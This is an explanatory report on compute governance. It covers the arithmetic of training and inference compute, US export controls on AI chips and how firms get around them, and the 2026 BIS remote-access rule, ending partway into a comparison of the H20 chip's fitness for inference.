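# Compute governance when training is concentrated and inference is cheap and distributed

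## What does compute governance control, and how do training and inference differ?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. Compute here means the amount of calculation that chips do, or their capacity to do it. Several governments already practise compute governance. The United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, the European Union attaches legal duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of compute, and several countries pay for computing centres for their own researchers.

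*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of compute governance. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, were writing about an industry in which new abilities came from a few very large training runs in a few very large data centres. How well their argument applies to running a finished model (inference) depends on what chips do during training and inference.

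### The basic terms

The calculations are mostly multiplications and additions of decimal numbers. Each one is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A job's size is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the compute a job uses to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, the chip's speed is the car's speed.

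An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of neural networks, and Nvidia's H100 is now the common standard for comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI counts other chips in "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A cluster is many AI chips linked closely enough to work on one job.

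A neural network is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers then shape what the model can do by showing it worked examples or rewarding it for good answers. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as when a chatbot answers a question.

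### Why training gathers and inference divides

In a large training run, the chips work in groups. Each group holds a copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of text to calculate how far and in which direction every parameter should move. Before the next batch can begin, the groups must average their results so that all the copies change in the same way. A run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

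For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one round of updates is about 200 gigabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries that in 16 seconds. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need more than four hours, leaving expensive chips idle. Large models also do not fit into one chip's memory, so the chips within a group exchange intermediate results far more often than once per batch. Developers therefore put the chips in one building, or in a few buildings with very fast links. Sastry and colleagues cite communication overhead as the reason clusters gather in large data centres. Engineers are working on ways to train with less communication, but the ordinary method still favours keeping the chips in one place.

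Copies of a model don't need to pool their work during inference, because answering a question leaves the parameters unchanged and one user's answer does not depend on another's. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that each text generation can use its own copy of the model on separate machines. The chips that hold a single copy do need fast links among themselves, but only a small number of chips are involved. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen chips would hold the parameters, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some working memory. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy of a frontier model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips".

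Companies with many users run inference in big data centres because it is cheaper. When a server handles many requests at once, each read of the parameters from memory serves all of them. Someone who needs only one copy of the model can do without that saving.

### The arithmetic of a large run

Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

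To process a token, a model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more FLOP, for a total of about six per active parameter per token. In many recent models, each token passes through only part of the network, and the parameters in that part are the active ones. They determine the amount of arithmetic in both training and inference, but memory has to hold all the parameters.

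A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 167 trillion tokens, and one with 400 billion after about 42 trillion.

The number of chips the run needs depends on how fast each chip calculates. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 in 16-bit arithmetic, and note that the H100 has the same peak. No run keeps its chips at their peak, because they wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run takes 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

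The number of chips needed is sensitive to the 40% figure. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, which is below their usual figure because the H800 has slower memory and links than the H100. At 35% the same run would take 33,000 chips, and at 15% it would take 78,000. So the usefulness of a training cluster depends heavily on the speed of its links.

An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Nvidia specification that Sastry and colleagues cite, so 29,000 chips would draw about 37 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. That is a big installation, but no longer a big share of a leading developer's equipment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the run in the example would occupy less than 2% of the company's chips. The largest known training run that Epoch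 AI lists was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the example.

If the same 10^26 FLOP were spent on inference, a model with 100 billion active parameters could produce about 50 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each, or roughly six for every person alive. Each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so an answer of that length, which has room for substantial step-by-step working, takes 2 × 10^15. Because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, the compute that pre-trained a model can later process three times as many tokens as the model saw in training.

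Fifty billion is somewhat high, because the rule of thumb leaves out the extra work of looking back over a long text, and inference usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. Even so, an organisation that wanted a million of these answers a day would need little hardware. At 10% utilisation, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for work that is mostly inference, it would need about 230 H100s drawing some 300 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the training cluster.

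### Four properties, tested twice

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and two people cannot use the same chip at once. From this difference and the way the industry makes chips, they derive four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

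They argue that these properties can serve three purposes: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for which they discuss reports from cloud companies and an international register of chips. Allocation means influencing who can build what, and how fast, for example by subsidising access. Enforcement means being able to act when someone breaks a rule. Their ideas for this include limiting the networking between chips and requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run goes ahead. The authors did not all agree on which of these measures would be desirable.

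**Detectability** is high for training because a cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs a building the size of several football fields, cooling plant, permits and a large grid connection. However, a developer could conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and Sastry and colleagues caution that finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. The detectability of inference depends on its scale. A service with hundreds of millions of users is as conspicuous as any training cluster, but a private copy of a model on three servers draws about 30 kilowatts, roughly as much as four home car chargers, and fits in an ordinary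 server room.

**Excludability** is also strong where someone needs 29,000 chips at once. Only a few companies can sell or rent out that many, whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and a cloud company can turn a customer away. To stop a person from running a model, a government would have to deny them a few dozen chips or keep the model itself from them. The model is a file that anyone can download if its developer has published the parameters, and if not, someone may steal it. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties but rate a trained model only "medium" for excludability and "low" for detectability. But a developer that keeps the parameters and answers requests on its own servers can cut off any customer it can identify.

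A training run ends, so its compute can be expressed as a single total in FLOP, which the developer can estimate in advance. Lawmakers have relied on this property, **quantifiability**, more than any other. People can still disagree about what to include in the total. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the usual figure covers only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Developers also report the figure themselves, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on reported training compute in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

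Inference operations can be counted as easily as training operations, but the count is less informative. It grows for as long as people use the model, and a large total may consist of millions of harmless requests, while a single dangerous request adds almost nothing to it. Chips' arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how much inference they can do, because much of the work is fetching parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

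The **concentrated supply chain** is the one property that training and inference share almost fully, since the same chips do both. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC needed, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A government that controls one of these steps can affect every later use of the chips. But inference can run on a wider range of hardware. Developers can compress a large model, or train a smaller one to imitate it (distillation), and run the result on chips that would be useless for training it.

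Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially when anyone can get the model's parameters. They would also leave small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. They see this weakness as a reason to control training, because regulators cannot find every copy of a model once it has spread. Some harms also do not depend on how widely a model is used. For example, a single copy could help design a pathogen, and people could then share the design without sharing the model. A government that wants to prevent such harms has to act while the model is still in training.

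The argument is good as long as dangerous abilities require a large training run. It weakens to the extent that better algorithms let smaller runs produce the same abilities, or that narrow models become dangerous with little compute. Sastry and colleagues list both among the limits of their approach. Training and inference have also become less separate since their paper was written, which adds a further difficulty.

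### Training that consists of inference

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts. The model receives a problem, say in mathematics or programming, and writes many answers to it. A grader, often another program, scores them. The training software then adjusts the parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the process repeats with new problems. Writing the answers is inference, and it works the same way as answering a customer's request.

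As a rule of thumb, each token in reinforcement learning takes 2 FLOP per active parameter to write and 6 to learn from, so writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer uses every answer. Writing takes a larger share of the chips' time if it runs at lower utilisation. At 10% utilisation for writing and 40% for learning, the chips spend about 57% of their time writing. This rises to about 73% if the developer discards half of the answers, because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because it is "inference-heavy".

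Developers also use inference to write synthetic text for training later models. This has two consequences for a regulator. First, the machines that generate training data do not have to exchange updates after every batch. They need a fresh copy of the parameters only from time to time, so this part of training can be split across locations, much as serving can. Second, a server's activity looks much the same to an observer whether it is answering a paying customer or generating data for the next model. The same chips can also switch between the two within a day.

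### How developers divide their compute

Older figures suggest that inference uses more computing resources than training. Sastry and colleagues cite Google, where inference took 60% of the energy used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud division, which put inference's share at 90%. Those figures come from companies that ran search, translation and voice recognition for billions of people. Developers of the most capable models divide their computing differently.

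The best recent figures are for Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances for a stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of this, or 27% at most, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. Free access to the company's Claude models accounted for up to another $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, about 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The last two amounts are partly the outlet's estimates. Anthropic also told investors that demand exceeded the compute it had, so the low share for customers reflects a shortage of compute as well as the company's choices.

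OpenAI's accounts for 2025 support the same conclusion, though less precisely, because they combine compute with salaries and other costs. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports $19.18 billion for research and development, compared with $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, which includes most of the expense of serving users.

Final training runs, which produce the released models, account for a small share of research and development spending. Denain and Wu estimate that they made up 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, and models that were never released. These estimates are highly uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and its estimated cost ranges from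 $5 million to $51 million. Final runs would also make up a somewhat larger share if measured in FLOP instead of money, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

The breakdown of Anthropic's spending for 2026 groups final training runs with all other research and internal use. Combining its proportions with Denain and Wu's range gives a rough estimate that about a quarter of a leading developer's compute serves paying customers, between 6% and 16% goes into final training runs, and more than half goes into experiments and internal use. This estimate may soon be out of date. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in the previous six months.

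A rule about the final run thus applies to a small part of what a developer's chips do, and that part is the one others can most cheaply repeat. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip much of the experimentation and reach the same result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that account but Z.ai's does not, and the evidence is thin because it covers only three companies. Better evidence would require developers to regularly disclose how they divide their compute. Anthropic has made a start with a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This is one of three measurements that Anthropic wants the public to be able to use to follow what such companies are doing.

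## How well do controls on the supply of AI chips hold?

Every AI chip, whether used for training or inference, reaches its owner through the same short chain of suppliers. US export controls act on that chain. They mainly target China, so we can judge them by how much computing power Chinese firms still get.

### From design to data centre

The supply chain starts with a designer, usually Nvidia, which designs the processor but owns no factory. TSMC in Taiwan prints the design onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. For the finest layers it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the high-bandwidth memory. These stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor and supply it with the model's parameters. TSMC or a specialist firm then joins the processor and memory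 in one package, and a server maker builds the packages into servers for data centres. Google, Amazon and AMD design chips that compete with Nvidia's, but they also rely on TSMC to make them.

Most of these steps happen outside the United States. The US regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the rule covers an advanced AI chip made in Taiwan, even after the chip is built into a foreign-made server.

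Governments intervene at several points in the chip supply chain, including sales of chipmaking equipment. ASML has never been allowed to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, although it sells older models there. It expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The Match Act, a bill now before Congress, would push US allies to end sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

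In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, added checks at the factory. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the firms that package and test the chips. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has specific grounds to conclude otherwise, such as US approval of the designer. In November 2026 BIS removed two of those grounds for designers with ties to China and many other countries. Israeli designers no longer count as "authorized", so those without individual approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

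All these checks happen before anyone has decided how the chip will be used. A foundry can find out who designed a chip and how powerful it is, but not whether it will train a model or answer customers' questions, because the eventual owner may not know yet. Refusing a shipment prevents both uses, as well as every harmless use.

### How chips reach Chinese firms anyway

National Law Review (2026) describes three ways a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could get around the restriction: have chips diverted through a third country, rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, or design its own chips and have a foreign foundry make them. The foundry rules address the third route, while circumvention through the first two has been more visible.

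Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The large training run in the previous section's example needed 29,000 H100s for 100 days. 10,000 chips would be too few for that run, while 140,000 would be enough for almost five such runs, but only if the buyers brought them together in large clusters. Scattered chips are more useful for inference, which can use a few dozen at a time.

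Court cases provide firmer evidence but cover much less of the smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner, who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $35,000 a chip, that is about 4,600 chips.

Documents from inside China suggest that the buyers include universities on a US blacklist, as Yang (2026) describes in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese documents, including procurement notices and construction contracts, and found plans and facilities worth over $3 billion that depend on restricted Nvidia processors, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (in Ukrainian). That sum cannot be converted into a number of chips because it includes construction and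 power supply, and some of the projects may exist only as plans.

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, involves both renting and suspected smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has bought more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, for between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the company rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department, which is running a criminal investigation, had not charged it by late November 2026.

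The official response was slow. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and carried out an on-site check with Singaporean authorities a month later, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. The department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List until seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026, Raj reports in *Explained*. Companies on the list need a licence to buy restricted US technology. The department listed seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called its unit's listing "erroneous".

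Chinese companies could rent computing time on advanced chips abroad without smuggling any. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of these chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the text did not mention computing time sold as a service. BIS had also told cloud companies that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

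### Checking where a chip is

An exporter usually doesn't know where a chip is after delivery. Location verification is a proposed way to check remotely whether the chip is still roughly where it should be.

The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot forge them. A trusted server at a known location later sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

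No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The time therefore sets an upper limit on the distance:

Distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Over optical fibre, where signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Checks from several servers narrow the area further.

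The method can prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network, and a disconnected chip sends no reply. In either case, someone has to inspect in person. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could leave a computer in Singapore to reply in the chip's place, so the check also depends on how well the hardware protects the key. A chip that stays in Singapore will also pass the check even if everyone using it is in China.

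The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check on exported chips compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require exported chips to be covered by a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The definition is loose enough to include both timed location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site, and Commerce would choose between them.

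Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who expects the auditors can move the evidence before they arrive, and that the deadline is too far off. The point about audits is fair but doesn't apply to electronic checks, which a server can repeat at random times. People also disagree about whether chipmakers could build such checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade body, calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman. But Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that tracking was technically feasible, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report relayed by Newsroom America.

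In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. The Senate had already added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the new momentum behind such measures to a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Eastland reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the three bills needed to go into the final defence package. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

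A bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would reward whistleblowers who report breaches of the chip rules, but it is not one of the three bills cleared for the defence package. Whistleblowers could expose breaches that location checks cannot detect, because an employee may know who a data centre's real customers are.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to rented chips with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.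 The statement also includes the unusual detail that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

The rule's main requirement is that a supplier get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Only the computing power that restricted companies can access counts towards the limit,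 so an operator with 50,000 chips stays under it if all its Chinese customers together have access to only 700 H100s.

A supplier can't easily claim ignorance under the rule, because knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted companies own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before going ahead. According to Holland & Knight, the requirement also covers a data centre whose customer isn't a restricted company but trains models for one or provides models to one. It can therefore apply to some inference as well as to training.

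If the owner of chips already installed abroad starts providing restricted companies with more computing power than permitted, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its own licence. This applies to American-run data centres abroad, and even to operators that had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence to continue.

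Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Chip controls rarely depend on how a chip is used, but this exemption does, so someone has to check that rented chips run only recommender systems.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary may add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Other law firms'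 summaries do not mention this.

BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The withdrawal also ended the rule's control on exporting the parameters of certain advanced models. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains in force worldwide.

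### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 TPP. Dividing 12 million by that figure gives 758 H100s. Faster chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, as the National Law Review has worked out:

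| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The 758 H100s fill 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about one megawatt in total at 10.2 kilowatts each. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Under the Diffusion Rule, a customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the old allowance was for chips shipped to one customer and the new limit is for computing power that restricted companies use at a site.

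Chips at the limit of 12 million TPP can do about 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, that falls to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the approximately 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

With 758 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years, and one on the scale of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take more than fifty. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese developer from renting a frontier-scale training cluster at one site without a licence, but it still allows a lot of inference. At 10% utilisation, the same chips could run a model with 100 billion active parameters and produce more than three million 10,000-token answers a day.

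A developer might try to stay below the limit by spreading its rented chips over many sites. BIS anticipated this, so it adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites that are connected physically or digitally and share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them as one.

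The provision fits training well, because the parts of a training run have to exchange results and so create the kind of link it describes. It fits inference less well, because a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and run separate copies of a model at each site. If the sites shared no workloads, none would seem to exceed the limit. BIS could object if the company used its own software to distribute requests among the sites, but it would have to compare the customer lists of all ten operators to notice this.

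The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States either. Chips there have never left the country, so under export law there is no export to license, and the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting them.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal dispute starts from BIS's earlier advice to cloud companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the agency power over exports of goods, software and technology. Someone in Shanghai who rents a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of calculations, which are none of these. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over such access. WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law, and that BIS's support for it suggests the agency once thought it needed new legislation.

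BIS regulates the chip instead of the service. It attaches a condition to the chip's sale and counts a later change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations already cover. This approach seems most persuasive for new shipments, where a supplier is plainly exporting something. It is harder to defend for chips that a foreign company imported lawfully years ago and now rents to a different customer without moving them. The 90-day deadline for existing data centres has a related weakness, because the rule does not specify which prohibition the licences for those data centres would lift.

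BIS also says that its 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" in China has always covered renting where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It tells companies in violation to report themselves voluntarily. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". A company that relied on the earlier advice must now decide whether to report something it had reason to think was legal as a violation. Even if a court rejected BIS's reading, the agency could still refuse licences for future chips. That may be enough reason to comply for an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia's latest products.

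### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Some of the evidence that the controls have an effect comes from the companies they target. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips because of the export ban, not money. Chinese companies have also rented computing capacity abroad, and Chinese buyers have paid smugglers and planned projects around chips they could not lawfully buy. They would have little reason to do this if domestic chips of equal quality were plentiful.

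This evidence has limits. A developer that blames a shortage of chips may be making excuses or lobbying for a change in the rules. Buyers may also prefer Nvidia's chips because of Nvidia's software, so smuggling does not prove that they had no alternative. And the more chips companies get by these means, the less the controls can be slowing them down.

Lawful sales have continued too. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences for certain chips for China would be refused with a review of each application on its merits. Companies with headquarters in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure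 includes products other than AI chips, and equipment that those companies may use outside China. By early December Nvidia had stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it was licensed to sell to China, to customers there.

Critics argue that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a market. The Townhall article compares them with the restrictions that Congress placed on American satellites in 1998, after which foreign manufacturers built a supply chain without US parts and advertised the fact. The article says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but it gives no source for either figure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, though he has an interest in showing that the controls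 hurt American companies.

Huawei's shipments grew by up to 90% in a year, if the figures are right, but they are still small beside the American total. Even if every one of those accelerators matched an H100, which is a generous assumption, half a year of shipments would equal about a third of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI alone. The controls also may not have caused the growth that followed them, since Beijing was subsidising domestic chipmaking long before 2022 and demand for AI chips has risen everywhere.

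The objection is strongest against limits on selling finished chips, because every Nvidia chip a Chinese company cannot buy is a possible sale for Huawei. It is weaker against limits on equipment and memory, which restrict how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. Huawei depends largely on SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, which must work without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC does not publish how many AI chips it produces, so estimates of Chinese output rely mainly on shipment figures like Huawei's, which outsiders cannot easily check.

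The controls can reduce China's computing power today and still strengthen its chip industry later. Which effect matters more depends on whether Chinese factories can expand faster than the restrictions on their equipment tighten. Chinese companies spend heavily on Nvidia's products, and some buyers go to some trouble to get the restricted ones, which suggests that domestic production does not yet meet their needs.

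## Do chip limits written for training also limit inference?

US export rules have mostly restricted chips by arithmetic speed, which matters more for training than for inference. Nvidia was therefore able to design a chip for China that is poor at training but better than the H100 at some kinds of inference.

### What each job needs from a chip

What an AI chip is good for depends largely on its arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and the speed of its links to other chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can fetch data, mainly the model's parameters, from its memory stacks.

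Pre-training needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Each chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each parameter many times per fetch from memory, and memory speed seldom limits training.

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip has all the prompt's tokens from the start and can process them together, so arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs, as it does in training. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the active parameters again for every token, and it does only about two operations with each parameter. The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

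Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of speed. Writing the practice answers is decode, while learning from them takes a lot of arithmetic.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits. The chip belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which also includes the H100 and H200. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs* lists the H20 as having 96 gigabytes of memory, 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls, uses the same figure for operations per second.

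| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 54,000 | 8.0 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. How this affects decode follows from a simple formula, which the technical notes *Memory-Bound Inference* apply to a smaller model:

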